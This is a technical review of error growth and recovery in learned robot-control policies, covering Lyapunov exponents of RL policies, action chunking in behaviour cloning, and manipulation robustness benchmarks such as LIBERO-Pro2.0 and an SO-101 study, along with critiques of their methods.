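The Lyapunov exponent is the value this rate approaches for a very small initial gap and a very long rollout. A system with n state variables has n exponents, one for each direction in which the states can differ. The largest one matters most, because almost any gap soon lines up with the direction in which gaps grow fastest. If the largest exponent is negative, nearby rollouts converge. For the controlled pole with ω₀ = 4 and ζ = 0.5, the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−2t), so the largest exponent is −2 per second.

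Applying the formula to a single pair of long rollouts badly underestimates a positive exponent, because the gap stops growing once it is as large as the motion itself. Suppose a gap of 0.0001 grows at a rate of 0.16 per step and the two robots can never be more than about one unit apart. The gap reaches this limit after 58 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the formula then gives ln(10,000)/1,000, or 0.009, about a seventeenth of the true rate.

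The remedy is to rescale the gap before it gets large. Every s steps, the experimenter records how much the gap has grown, moves the second state back towards the first until the gap is d₀ again, and continues. After m such intervals the estimate is

λ ≈ (1/(ms)) Σ ln(dᵢ/d₀)

where dᵢ is the gap at the end of interval i, just before rescaling. To estimate all n exponents, the experimenter follows n gaps at once and makes them perpendicular again at each rescaling, since otherwise they would all turn towards the fastest direction. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of a small volume of starting states. When the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, nearby rollouts separate while all of them stay within a bounded region. Such a system is chaotic.

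### Chaotic policies with high rewards

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on policies trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. SAC and TD3 are actor-critic methods. Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on rollouts that the model predicts. The seven simulated tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. Young and Pugeault trained each algorithm three times per task. They measured the exponents from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps, starting with a gap of 0.0001 and rescaling it every 10 steps.

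On the point-mass and pole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative largest exponents, so their rollouts converged, while Dreamer V3's were small and positive. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion, although their policies earned far more reward than a robot that does nothing. Dreamer V3's highest exponent, 0.169, was on the standing task, where it earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points. Young and Pugeault don't state the unit, but a rate per step fits how fast their plotted rollouts separate. At that rate, a gap between rollouts doubles about every four steps.

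Without control, the largest exponent was zero in every environment, so the policies do change how errors grow. But a walker without motor torque collapses and lies still, so the comparison can't separate a flaw in the policy from the difficulty of staying on two legs.

For a walker, zero is also the best possible exponent. If it walks equally well from any point on the floor, a rollout that starts one centimetre ahead stays one centimetre ahead. A difference in timing along a limit cycle also persists. A policy can achieve a negative exponent in the point-mass and pole tasks because they have a fixed target.

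### Why a positive exponent need not mean a fall

A positive exponent means that two rollouts drift apart, but both may still perform well. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) keeps x between 0 and 1 forever, but its exponent is ln 2, so a small gap doubles at each step on average. If failure means leaving that interval, the system never fails. Similarly, two walkers half a stride out of step are far apart in state space because they have opposite legs forward, but both are upright.

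In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) measured a finite-time exponent, which averages error growth only from the start of a rollout until the system reaches its goal. Their tasks had no contacts or friction. The exponent was negative on three easy tasks, including a cart with one pole. It was 0.32 for a cart with two poles and 0.81 for a cart with three, yet SAC solved both. Because the exponent doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches its goal, a system can amplify errors during the swing-up and still come to rest.

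In the same experiments, the positive exponents did predict where an inaccurate model would cause trouble. Ramesh and Ravindran trained policies on rollouts predicted by either a standard neural network or one with the laws of mechanics built in. With the standard network, training failed on three of the four tasks with positive exponents and on none of the others. The more accurate network led to a successful policy on all seven tasks. Prediction errors grow at roughly the same rate as differences between starting states, so a poor model's predictions soon become useless in a chaotic system.

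Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the rewards. On the pole tasks, Dreamer V3's reward exponent was negative even though its states diverged, because the pole kept moving within a region of high reward. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponents were positive. In one SAC walking policy, tiny changes to the starting state altered the total reward considerably, and some rollouts scored badly despite a high average. Chaos therefore harms performance only in some cases, and the exponent of the states alone isn't enough to identify them.

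Chaos can also make training harder. A small change to the policy alters the state slightly, and the resulting gap grows like e^(λt), while discounting gives later rewards a weight of γᵗ. According to a theorem that Young and Pugeault cite, the effect on total discounted reward is guaranteed to be at most proportional to the change only if λ is below −ln γ. With γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.010, and Dreamer V3's exponents exceeded it on all seven tasks. Above the threshold, the bound is proportional to the change raised to the power −ln γ/λ. On the walking task that power is 0.06, so halving a change to the policy lowers the bound on its effect by only about 4 per cent.

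### Training for a smaller exponent

To reduce the exponents, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Dreamer's model is random, so it can predict several futures from the same state. They had it predict three and penalised the policy by

Σ [ Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ) ]

where Sₜ contains the three predicted states at step t and Hₜ the model's three internal memory states. The sum runs over the prediction horizon of 15 steps. The penalty discourages actions after which the predictions spread apart. It is only a proxy for the exponent, because predictions can also spread when the model has seen little data about a situation, even if the real motion there is stable.

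| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, original | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

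The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative only for the point mass. On the standing task, a gap of 0.0001 took about 55 steps to grow to one unit without the penalty and 141 with it. On the walking task, the penalty added only about eight steps.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation on all the tasks except the point mass. The policies trained with the penalty earned more reward than the originals on four tasks and about the same on the standing and cheetah tasks. These gains don't match the changes in the exponent. The exponent fell by far the most of the six tasks on standing, where the motion diverged less but reward showed no clear gain. Swing-up gained reward even though its exponent had risen. The penalty may therefore work partly in another way, perhaps by keeping the policy in situations that the model predicts well. With only three training runs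 per setting, chance may also explain some of the pattern.

### Incremental stability and compounding error

A policy trained by behaviour cloning makes a small error at almost every step, so the growth of errors affects it even without an outside disturbance. The relevant property is incremental stability. A system has it, in the exponential form that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use, if any two trajectories x and x′ with actions u and u′ satisfy

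|xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₁ − x′₁| + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ|uₖ − u′ₖ|

where the sum runs over steps k = 1 to t, C is at least one and ρ lies between zero and one. The first term limits the effect of different starts, and the second adds up the effects of different actions, with old differences counting for less. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, an initial gap of one centimetre is at most 0.24 centimetres after 20 steps. An action error of constant size e can never open a gap of more than Ce/(1 − ρ) = 20e.

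Unlike input-to-state stability, which compares a trajectory with an equilibrium, incremental stability compares trajectories with each other, so it also suits a machine that never comes to rest. It is a stronger condition than a negative Lyapunov exponent, because it implies a largest exponent of at most ln ρ, here −0.105 per step, and also covers gaps of any size between trajectories.

The training error of a cloned policy measures how far its actions are from the expert's in the states that the expert visited. Once the policy runs on its own, its errors move the machine into other states, where its actions may be even worse, a problem known as compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the cloned policy and the machine together are incrementally stable, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task. But the expert's stability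 doesn't carry over to the cloned policy.

A one-variable example shows why. Machine A follows x → 0.5x + u and machine B follows x → 0.5x − u. Both return to zero without control. Using u = −x on machine A or u = x on machine B gives x → −0.5x, which is also stable. Swapping the two control laws gives x → 1.5x, so any nonzero x grows without limit. If x is zero throughout the demonstrations, every recorded action is zero under either law, and the learner has no data to distinguish the two machines.

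In this example, the learner could safely do nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct larger systems in which doing nothing would copy the expert badly. They consider all algorithms that return a smooth policy whose action depends only on the current state, apart from noise that is the same everywhere. For each such algorithm there is a stable machine with a stable expert on which the error in use is at least proportional to

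min{ 1.05ᴴε, c }

Here H is the number of steps, ε is a training error that a suitable algorithm could achieve with the same number of demonstrations, and c is a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This is a worst case, so it does not predict the error on an ordinary task, but it rules out a general guarantee for such policies.

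Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these systems. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better, and better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control outperformed every learned policy because the system was stable by itself.

### How action chunks limit the growth

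An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts at once and executes before its next observation. The one-variable example shows how chunking can reduce errors, even though the policy can't correct them during a chunk.

Suppose that the learner wrongly adopts the law u = x on machine A. If it observes the state at every step, x grows to 58 times its starting value in ten steps. Suppose instead that it commits to a chunk of two actions after each observation. On machine B, for which the law was right, the actions after a start at x would be x and then −0.5x, so the learner chooses these. On machine A, the first action takes the state to 1.5x and the second takes it to 0.5 × 1.5x − 0.5x = 0.25x. After five such chunks, or ten steps, x is less than a thousandth of its starting value. The law is as wrong as before, but machine A is stable on its own, so the error shrinks between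 observations.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version. They assume that the machine is incrementally stable without feedback and that the chunks come from a policy that would stabilise some machine, even if it is the wrong one. The real loop is then stable if the chunk length ℓ satisfies

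ℓ > ln A / ln(1/ρ)

where A depends on C and on how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. Roughly, each new observation can multiply a gap by up to A, and the ℓ steps that follow multiply it by ρ^ℓ, so the product has to be below one. With A = 10, the chunk needs 22 steps if ρ is 0.9 and 230 if ρ is 0.99. The error in use is then at most a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the length of the task. The policy has to execute the whole chunk for this to work. Predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't give the guarantee.

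A pole on a cart fails the condition, because without feedback even a slight lean grows until the pole falls. Robot arms can meet it if a fast low-level controller tracks the positions the policy commands. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for machines that are unstable without feedback, any algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations will have exponential error growth in the worst case.

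Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the executed action during some demonstrations but record the action the expert intended, so the data include recoveries from small errors. They keep the other demonstrations free of noise because noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path. On a simulated cheetah-like robot, this worked about as well as methods that collect new expert corrections after each round of training.

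*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) limits how sharply the cloned policy's actions can change with the measured state. This gives bounds on stability when the sensors are wrong by a limited amount. In the paper's experiments, more robust policies performed worse when there were no disturbances.

#### A rival explanation for chunks

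Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, a preprint, argue that committing to several actions is often unnecessary. They compare chunks with delayed policies, which choose an action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. Chunks and delayed policies share an advantage: the older state contains less accumulated error. In the one-variable example, a policy that plays −0.5 times the previous state produces

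xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁

which also converges to zero.

Their theorem covers systems that neither enlarge a gap between states nor amplify a difference in actions. In these systems, the error of a policy that acts on the current state can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps. The bound is (k + 1)^(H/k) both for a policy that executes chunks of k actions and for one that acts on observations k steps old. With H = 100 and k = 10, this lowers the figure from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰. Both figures are far too large to predict a real robot's error, but the equal bounds suggest that using old observations could account for much of the benefit of chunking.

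The experiments support this only in part. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that used the current observation succeeded in 68.9 per cent of runs, one that used chunks in 89.2 per cent and a delayed policy in 94.0 per cent. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, their success rates were 28.0, 75.2 and 51.6 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the chunked and delayed policies to averaging. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from several different past observations, and using them all evens out the errors in its predictions. When they chose the delay at random at each step, the delayed policy's success rate on the tool task rose to 71.8 per cent.

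Part of the benefit of action chunking comes from handling pauses, which is unrelated to error growth. Human demonstrators often pause, for example after reaching a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the current state can't determine how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk of actions can contain the whole pause.

### Measuring error growth in robot manipulation

Zhang and colleagues assume a single contraction rate ρ for the whole machine. Goyal measured the rate separately at thousands of states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks (*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, preprint, October 2026). The tasks come from the robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa benchmarks. The RoboCasa policy is GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose model from Nvidia. The others are diffusion policies, each trained for one task.

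At each state, Goyal added a random error to the part of the first action that moves the gripper. The error's typical size matched the policy's prediction error on demonstrations held back from training. In the open-loop test, the simulator replayed the remaining recorded actions without correction. In the closed-loop test, the policy chose a new action at every step.

These policies' actions depend on random numbers, so in the closed-loop test, two rollouts from the same state would separate even without an injected error. Goyal therefore gave the disturbed and undisturbed rollouts the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers, so that any gap between them comes from the injected error. The policy must also generate the undisturbed rollout, because comparing the policy with a recorded demonstration would mix the effect of the error with ordinary differences between policy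 and demonstrator.

Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the gap,

ln|yⱼ − y′ⱼ| ≈ α + λj

where y is a task measurement in the undisturbed rollout, y′ is the same measurement in the disturbed one and j counts the steps. The slope λ is a local growth rate. It resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but it covers only 24 steps, starts from an error of realistic size and involves no rescaling.

Goyal averaged the slope over eight injected errors and labelled a state unstable if the average was positive and stable if it was negative, provided the average passed two tests. Its absolute value had to be at least ln 2/24 = 0.0289 per step, enough to double or halve the gap over the 24-step window, and it had to be at least 2.365 standard errors from zero. All other states went into a "deadband", which includes both slow changes and uncertain measurements.

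#### Replaying the actions

In the open-loop test at demonstration states, 67 to 96 per cent of states fell into the deadband, depending on the task. Between 3 and 31 per cent were unstable, and at most 5.5 per cent were stable. On the lift task, 543 of 2,485 states passed the size test and nearly all of these also passed the second test, so 21.1 per cent of the task's states were unstable. No state on that task was clearly stable.

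These shares depend heavily on the fitting window. Goyal refitted the same rollouts using only the first eight steps, for which the threshold is (ln 2)/8 = 0.0866 per step.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool hang | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
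| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

The unstable share rises even though the threshold is three times as high, because the error grows mostly in the early steps and then levels off. Suppose ln|y − y′| rises by 0.1 per step for eight steps and then stays constant, so that the error more than doubles and does not shrink again. The slope over the first eight steps is 0.1, which makes the state unstable, but a line fitted to all 24 steps has a slope of 0.023, which puts the same state in the deadband.

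The robot's command format may explain this pattern, although Goyal doesn't test the idea. If each command tells the gripper how far to move from where it is, one wrong command shifts the gripper, and replaying the rest preserves the shift. The gap would grow for a few steps while the arm catches up with the wrong command, then stay constant. If each command instead gives a position in the room, the next correct command would remove most of the error.

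The measurements are evidence against the assumption of fast contraction, but they don't refute the theorem by Zhang and colleagues. The constant C allows a gap to grow at first if it shrinks later, and some states in the deadband may be contracting slowly. But slow contraction would be of little practical use. At a rate of 0.0289 per step and with A = 10, a chunk would need about 80 steps, while the diffusion policies in these tests predict only eight. A single value of ρ also describes a task poorly. On tool hang, the middle 90 per cent of growth rates ranged from −0.025 to 0.114 per step.

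#### Letting the policy replan

Goyal ran the closed-loop test on the ten tasks that had a trained policy. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, meaning that errors clearly contracted. The preprint doesn't give the number of closed-loop tests per task, but if it matches the 3,000 or so open-loop tests at the same kind of state, at most about 3 per cent were stable. At almost no states did an error grow during replay but shrink when the policy replanned.

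Goyal also concludes that replanning often removes clear growth, moving states from unstable to the deadband. For robomimic and MimicGen, that comparison appears to use an eight-step window for replaying a chunk and a 24-step window for replanning. The longer window alone moves many states into the deadband, as the lift task shows, so the change can't be attributed to the policy. The windows match only on RoboCasa. The finding that contraction is rare under replanning doesn't depend on this comparison.

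That scarcity may arise because demonstrations contain few recoveries, so the policy has little to copy after an error. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and their corrections, which is consistent with the noise that Zhang and colleagues add, but did not train a policy this way. Some policies may also recover without returning to the undisturbed path. For example, a gripper that reaches the same cup by a different route can stay far from that path along the way and still complete the task.

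Camera images may give some warning of where errors will grow. Goyal trained a network to distinguish unstable from stable states using images and joint readings. In open-loop tests at demonstration states and at states the policy reached, the network was given one state of each kind and ranked the unstable one higher in 63 to 94 per cent of cases. These figures leave out tasks with too few stable states. The network was much worse at predicting the growth rate itself, and its closed-loop predictions were less consistent across tasks.

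### From small errors to large pushes

A local growth rate contains no information about the size of the basin of attraction. Consider

ẋ = −x + x³/R²

Near zero the cubic term is negligible, so small errors shrink at a rate of 1 per second for every value of R. But the basin is the interval from −R to R, which can have any width.

A negative exponent describes the last part of a successful recovery. Once a pole balanced on a cart is close to upright, its error shrinks at the rate given by the exponent, whatever push came before. The exponent doesn't show how long the pole takes to get that close.

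When the exponent is positive, a walking robot that survives a push doesn't return to the path it would have followed otherwise. Its distance from the undisturbed rollout may never shrink, so the experimenter has to judge recovery from quantities such as tilt and speed. A positive exponent also makes a push harder to repeat. Dreamer V3's exponent on the walking task is 0.161 per step, so reproducing the starting state ten times more accurately keeps two rollouts together for only 14 more steps.

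Goyal's paired rollouts could help connect the two scales. The injected errors were about as large as the policy's own mistakes, but an experimenter could repeat the test with increasingly large disturbances. If the policy contracts small errors, the disturbance size at which the gap between the rollouts no longer closes would show roughly how far the contraction extends in that direction.

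## Recovery in manipulation tasks that have no resting state

Goyal's paired rollouts show whether a robot arm returns to the path it would have followed without a disturbance. Picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf has no equilibrium, because the arm must keep moving until the cup is on the shelf, and no limit cycle, because the arm does the job once. The arm doesn't need to return to its original path, because many paths succeed. Returning is sometimes wrong, because if someone moves the cup while the arm is reaching for it, the original path no longer leads to the cup.

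Manipulation benchmarks count a recovery when the robot completes the task within the time limit after a disturbance. Any successful path counts, and the criterion still works if the goal moves. Like any success rate, it doesn't show how long the recovery took, and it counts a run that fails for reasons unrelated to the disturbance as a failed recovery.

### A policy that returns to its path and fails

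Let x be the gripper's position along the table in centimetres, with the cup's usual place at zero. The gripper can grasp the cup from up to 2 centimetres away. Policy A has learned where the cup usually stands and ignores the camera:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ

Policy B steers towards c, the cup's position in the camera image:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5(c − xₜ)

While the cup stays in its usual place, c is zero and policies A and B behave identically, so a push test shows no difference between them. If someone pushes the gripper 10 centimetres to the side, its distance from the cup falls to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 centimetres, so it can grasp after three steps. For both policies, the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69 per step, and the basin of attraction is the whole line.

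Now suppose someone moves the cup 10 centimetres just as the gripper arrives at zero. Policy A stays at zero, on its nominal trajectory, and misses the cup. Policy B moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 centimetres and grasps the cup. Because B's distance from the nominal trajectory grows towards 10 centimetres, B would fail a test of return to that trajectory, while A would pass.

An experimenter could measure the distance to the cup, x − c, which halves at every step for B and stays at 10 centimetres for A. But this distance matters only until the grasp. After that the target is the shelf, and the arm may have to move away from it temporarily if something blocks the way. Each phase of the task would need its own error measure.

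Following the image can also be a mistake. If someone knocks the camera and the cup does not move, the cup may appear 10 centimetres from its true position. Policy B then reaches for the wrong spot, while A succeeds. The pole's controller did not have this problem because its target was fixed, but a manipulation policy has to infer from the same image both where the target is and whether the image is accurate.

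### Disturbances during a task

The preprint *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) found real policies that behave like A. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the target object, arms still reached for its usual training position. When they removed the object or swapped it for another, the arms carried out the original grasp. Replacing the instruction with meaningless tokens hardly changed the movements. These are selected examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't prove memorisation.

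The benchmark tests 17 policies on eight tasks. It applies 22 kinds of change before a run and 20 during it, such as moving the target, blocking the arm's route, cutting off a camera or repeating an old command. Each task's goal and success criterion stay the same. Without disturbances, the policies succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5 per cent of runs. Disturbances during the run lowered every policy's success rate, by 16.7 to 32.5 percentage points and by 26.5 on average.

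That average weights 20 very different disturbances equally. The table shows success rates for three policies. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, and LingBot-VA is a world-action model, which also predicts how the scene will change.

| Disturbance during the run | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Irrelevant objects moved | 95.3% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
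| Lighting changed | 94.2% | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Target moved before the grasp | 5.4% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Destination moved after the grasp | 24.3% | 76.9% | 29.2% |
| Obstacle on the arm's route | 16.8% | 21.1% | 92.5% |
| Carried object put back within reach | 18.3% | 65.3% | 1.3% |

All three policies cope well with changes they can safely ignore, but each fails on a different set of the changes that require a new movement. LingBot-VA has the highest average of all 17 policies under disturbances, 81.8 per cent, yet it almost never recovers when the object it is carrying ends up back on the table. π0.5 would be a better choice where dropped objects are expected, although its average is eight points lower.

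#### The same change before and during a run

The same change can have a different effect depending on whether it happens before or during a run. π0.5 succeeded in 73.3 per cent of runs when the target started in a new place, but in 50.4 per cent when the target moved during the approach. For OpenVLA-OFT the rates were 36.2 and 5.4 per cent. LingBot-VA, by contrast, did better when the camera moved partway through the run (60.8 per cent) than when it moved beforehand (6.3 per cent).

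How long the change lasts probably explains much of the camera result. Moving the camera before the run affects every image, while moving it during the run leaves the first images unchanged and in some scenes is temporary. The researchers also set the size and direction of each change separately for each task, so the two versions may differ in more than timing. The results still show that a test with rearranged starting scenes can't replace a test with disturbances during the run.

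### Three tests of why policies fail

Three further tests covered five policies: OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, the world-action models FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, and Anchor-Align, which was trained for robustness. The appendix describes some of the interventions differently from the main text, which changes what the results mean.

OpenVLA-OFT's results need particular caution because something about testing with frozen images or a recovery intervention seems to have impaired the model regardless of the disturbance. Its success rate under these conditions never exceeded 56 per cent, even when the disturbance was a reworded instruction that it otherwise handled in 95.4 per cent of runs.

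#### Frozen images

The first test measures how much a policy benefits from new images after a disturbance. If S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the rate without it, the feedback gain is

G = (S₁,live − S₁,freeze) − (S₀,live − S₀,freeze)

The first bracket is the benefit of live images when there is a disturbance, and the second is their ordinary benefit. For π0.5, when the carried object is put back on the table,

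G = (65.3 − 19.4) − (93.3 − 88.1) = 40.7 points

so new images matter far more than usual. Without them, the policy presumably carries on as if it still held the object.

According to the main text, a policy in the frozen condition gets no new images after the disturbance, but the appendix limits the freeze to one-eighth of the steps that the policy normally needs for the task. The test therefore measures how much a delay in new images harms performance. π0.5 could still succeed in 41.3 per cent of runs when the target moved during a freeze because it saw the new position later.

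Averaged over all 20 disturbances, G was negative for every policy, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that a negative G doesn't mean new images are useless. G can be negative partly because success rates can't fall below zero. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4 per cent of runs with live images, so freezing them could lower its success rate by at most 5.4 points. When nothing moved, freezing lowered the rate by 51.5 points, which makes G −46.1.

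Camera faults distort G in another way. If a camera cuts out, the freeze replaces a useless image with the last good one. In these runs π0.5 succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time with frozen images and 65.8 per cent with live ones, so here G mostly reflects the damage done by bad images. Frozen images also helped when an obstacle appeared, raising Cosmos Policy's success rate from 9.0 to 50.0 per cent. The preprint doesn't explain why, but the obstacle can't simply have missed the arm's old route, because replaying the old actions succeeded in only 15 per cent of runs.

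#### The interval between observations

An action chunk limits the growth of small errors if the machine is stable by itself, but it also delays the response to a moved object. The second test fixed H, the number of actions each policy predicts, and varied K, the number it executes before observing again. It used five disturbances that require a new plan: a moved target, a moved destination, a blocked destination, a blocked route and a dropped object.

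The average success rate was 21.6 per cent when policies executed the full chunk, 24.1 per cent with half the chunk and 19.2 per cent with one-eighth, so more frequent observation helped up to a point and then hurt. All three rates are low, and the same policies averaged about 26 per cent on these disturbances with their default settings. More frequent observation can't help much if the policy hasn't learned how to respond to the change.

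The averages also combine different intervals, because one-eighth of a chunk is one action for OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and Anchor-Align, two for Cosmos Policy and four for FastWAM. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, which have the longest chunks, gained most from shorter intervals, while Anchor-Align did better with longer ones. This pattern is consistent with an interval of several actions being best for all of them, which a comparison by fractions of a chunk would obscure.

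#### Hold, retry or reset

The third test intervenes after the disturbance. Hold pauses the robot, Retry replays the actions from a run without a disturbance, and Reset puts the arm back in the pose it had before the disturbance. The effect of each is the change in success rate compared with letting the policy continue:

Δ = S_intervention − S_continue

The reported gains from Hold are not good evidence that waiting helps. Hold raised the average success rate by 18.9 to 28.1 points for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT, whose rate fell by 15.7 points. A pause alone shouldn't help a policy find a target that has moved permanently, yet Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.1 per cent of those runs with Hold, compared with 21.7 per cent when it continued. With Hold, π0.5 succeeded in exactly 93.1 per cent of runs under each of ten different disturbances, including a moved camera, a repeated command and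 a reworded instruction. The most likely explanation is that the disturbance ended, or the simulator undid it, before the policy resumed. The preprint doesn't state how long the pause lasted or whether the scene was restored.

Retry corresponds to policy A from the earlier example, because it repeats the old movements whatever has happened. It lowered success by 16.8 to 40.8 points on average, but the individual results were sharply split, as the table shows for π0.5.

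| Disturbance | Continue | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 50.4% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| Carried object put back on the table | 65.3% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| Arm displaced | 78.3% | 11.9% | 96.3% |
| Camera moved | 16.3% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Camera cut out | 65.8% | 99.4% | 65.0% |

Retry, which repeats the old actions, was the worst intervention when the target had moved, succeeding in at most 1.9 per cent of runs for all five policies. It was the best when only the camera had moved or failed, because the objects were still in place and the old actions worked almost every time. A policy that could distinguish the two causes could keep to its plan after a camera disturbance and rely on the camera after an object moves.

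Reset helps when the disturbance has moved only the arm. After the arm was displaced, it raised success by 5.5 to 21.2 points for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT. This is the only case in the table where the task needs recovery in the classical sense, a return to the earlier state. Retry probably fails in this case because replaying relative movement commands preserves the displacement. Reset does not help when the target has moved, because the arm's position did not cause the failure.

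### Combined disturbances

To test whether robustness to single changes carries over to combinations, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares the success rate p for a combination C with the rate for its hardest component:

Δ(C) = p(C) − min p(cᵢ)

A negative value is not surprising on its own. If two changes independently cause failure in 20 per cent of runs each, success under both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, which is 16 points below the rate under either change alone. The product of the separate success rates is therefore a better baseline.

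π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 per cent of runs with a tighter container opening in a changed position, and in 92.5 per cent with a recoloured object. If the failures were independent, it would succeed in about 65 per cent of runs with both changes together, but the measured rate was 12.5 per cent. Other combinations did little harm. With a resized object on a table with a new texture, success rates were between 73.8 and 82.5 per cent.

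The single-disturbance scores did not predict the scores for combinations, but the policies may not be the reason. In all three combinations that include the tighter opening, every policy scored between 9.2 and 12.9 per cent. One task in eight is 12.5 per cent, so perhaps the same task remained easy for every policy while the other seven became nearly impossible. Five policies with different designs would be unlikely to fall to the same level unless the combined scene itself caused the failures.

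The five policies succeeded in 15 to 21 per cent of runs when the destination was blocked, but in 60 to 81 per cent when the researchers also displaced the arm. An additional disturbance should not make a task so much easier, so the obstruction may have been missing or shorter in the combined runs. The researchers did six rounds of video review for scenes with a single change, but they do not describe a similar review of the combinations. The combined results need to be replicated, with a check that each task is still possible.

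### Recovery from a policy's own failures

An experimenter can also wait for a policy to fail on its own. Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in the preprint *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, using a cheap open-source robot arm whose loose joints and imprecise motors cause many errors. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy then attempted each task 20 times on the real arm.

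The recovery rate is the number of failures from which the policy returns to a valid state and continues, divided by the number of recovery opportunities. π0.5 scored 30.77 per cent, and ACT, a smaller policy trained by behaviour cloning with action chunks, scored 6.45 per cent. The samples are too small to justify two decimal places, since ACT's figure is 2 recoveries out of 31. If the opportunities are independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 to 21 per cent for ACT and 17 to 50 per cent for π0.5.

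| Policy | Task success | Recoveries, all tasks | Recoveries, packing | Recoveries, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 of 26 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 14 |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 of 39 | 5 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 of 31 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 14 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 15 |

The difference in recovery between π0.5 and ACT comes entirely from the snack-packing task. On the other three tasks combined, each had 2 recoveries out of 14. The data support a claim that π0.5 recovers better when packing snacks, where it can go back for an item it has missed or dropped, but they are too limited to rank the two policies in general.

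#### Policies that choose their own test

A deeper problem with this measure is that each policy's own behaviour determines which failures it has to recover from. Suppose that two policies both recover from 80 per cent of slight slips and 10 per cent of toppled objects. The first topples 10 objects and has no slips, so it recovers once, a rate of 10 per cent. The second also topples 10 objects but slips 30 times as well. It recovers from 25 of its 40 failures, a rate of 62.5 per cent, which is about six times the first policy's rate even though it fails more often.

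The direction of this bias in the SO-101 results is unknown. π0.5 had fewer opportunities to recover than the other policies, and its opportunities may have been harder or easier than theirs. Yu and Qiu could reduce the bias by reporting recoveries separately for each kind of failure, or by starting every policy from the same set of failed states.

The counts also don't match the stated definition, which treats every failure during a run as an opportunity. ACT failed all 20 of its block-sorting runs, so it had at least 20 opportunities, but the results table lists only seven. Counting at least one opportunity for each failed run and each run that recovered and succeeded gives ACT at least 55 and π0.5 at least 43, which lowers their recovery rates to at most 3.6 and 18.6 per cent. π0.5 still has the higher rate, but another laboratory couldn't reproduce these rates unless Yu and Qiu explained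 which failures they counted.

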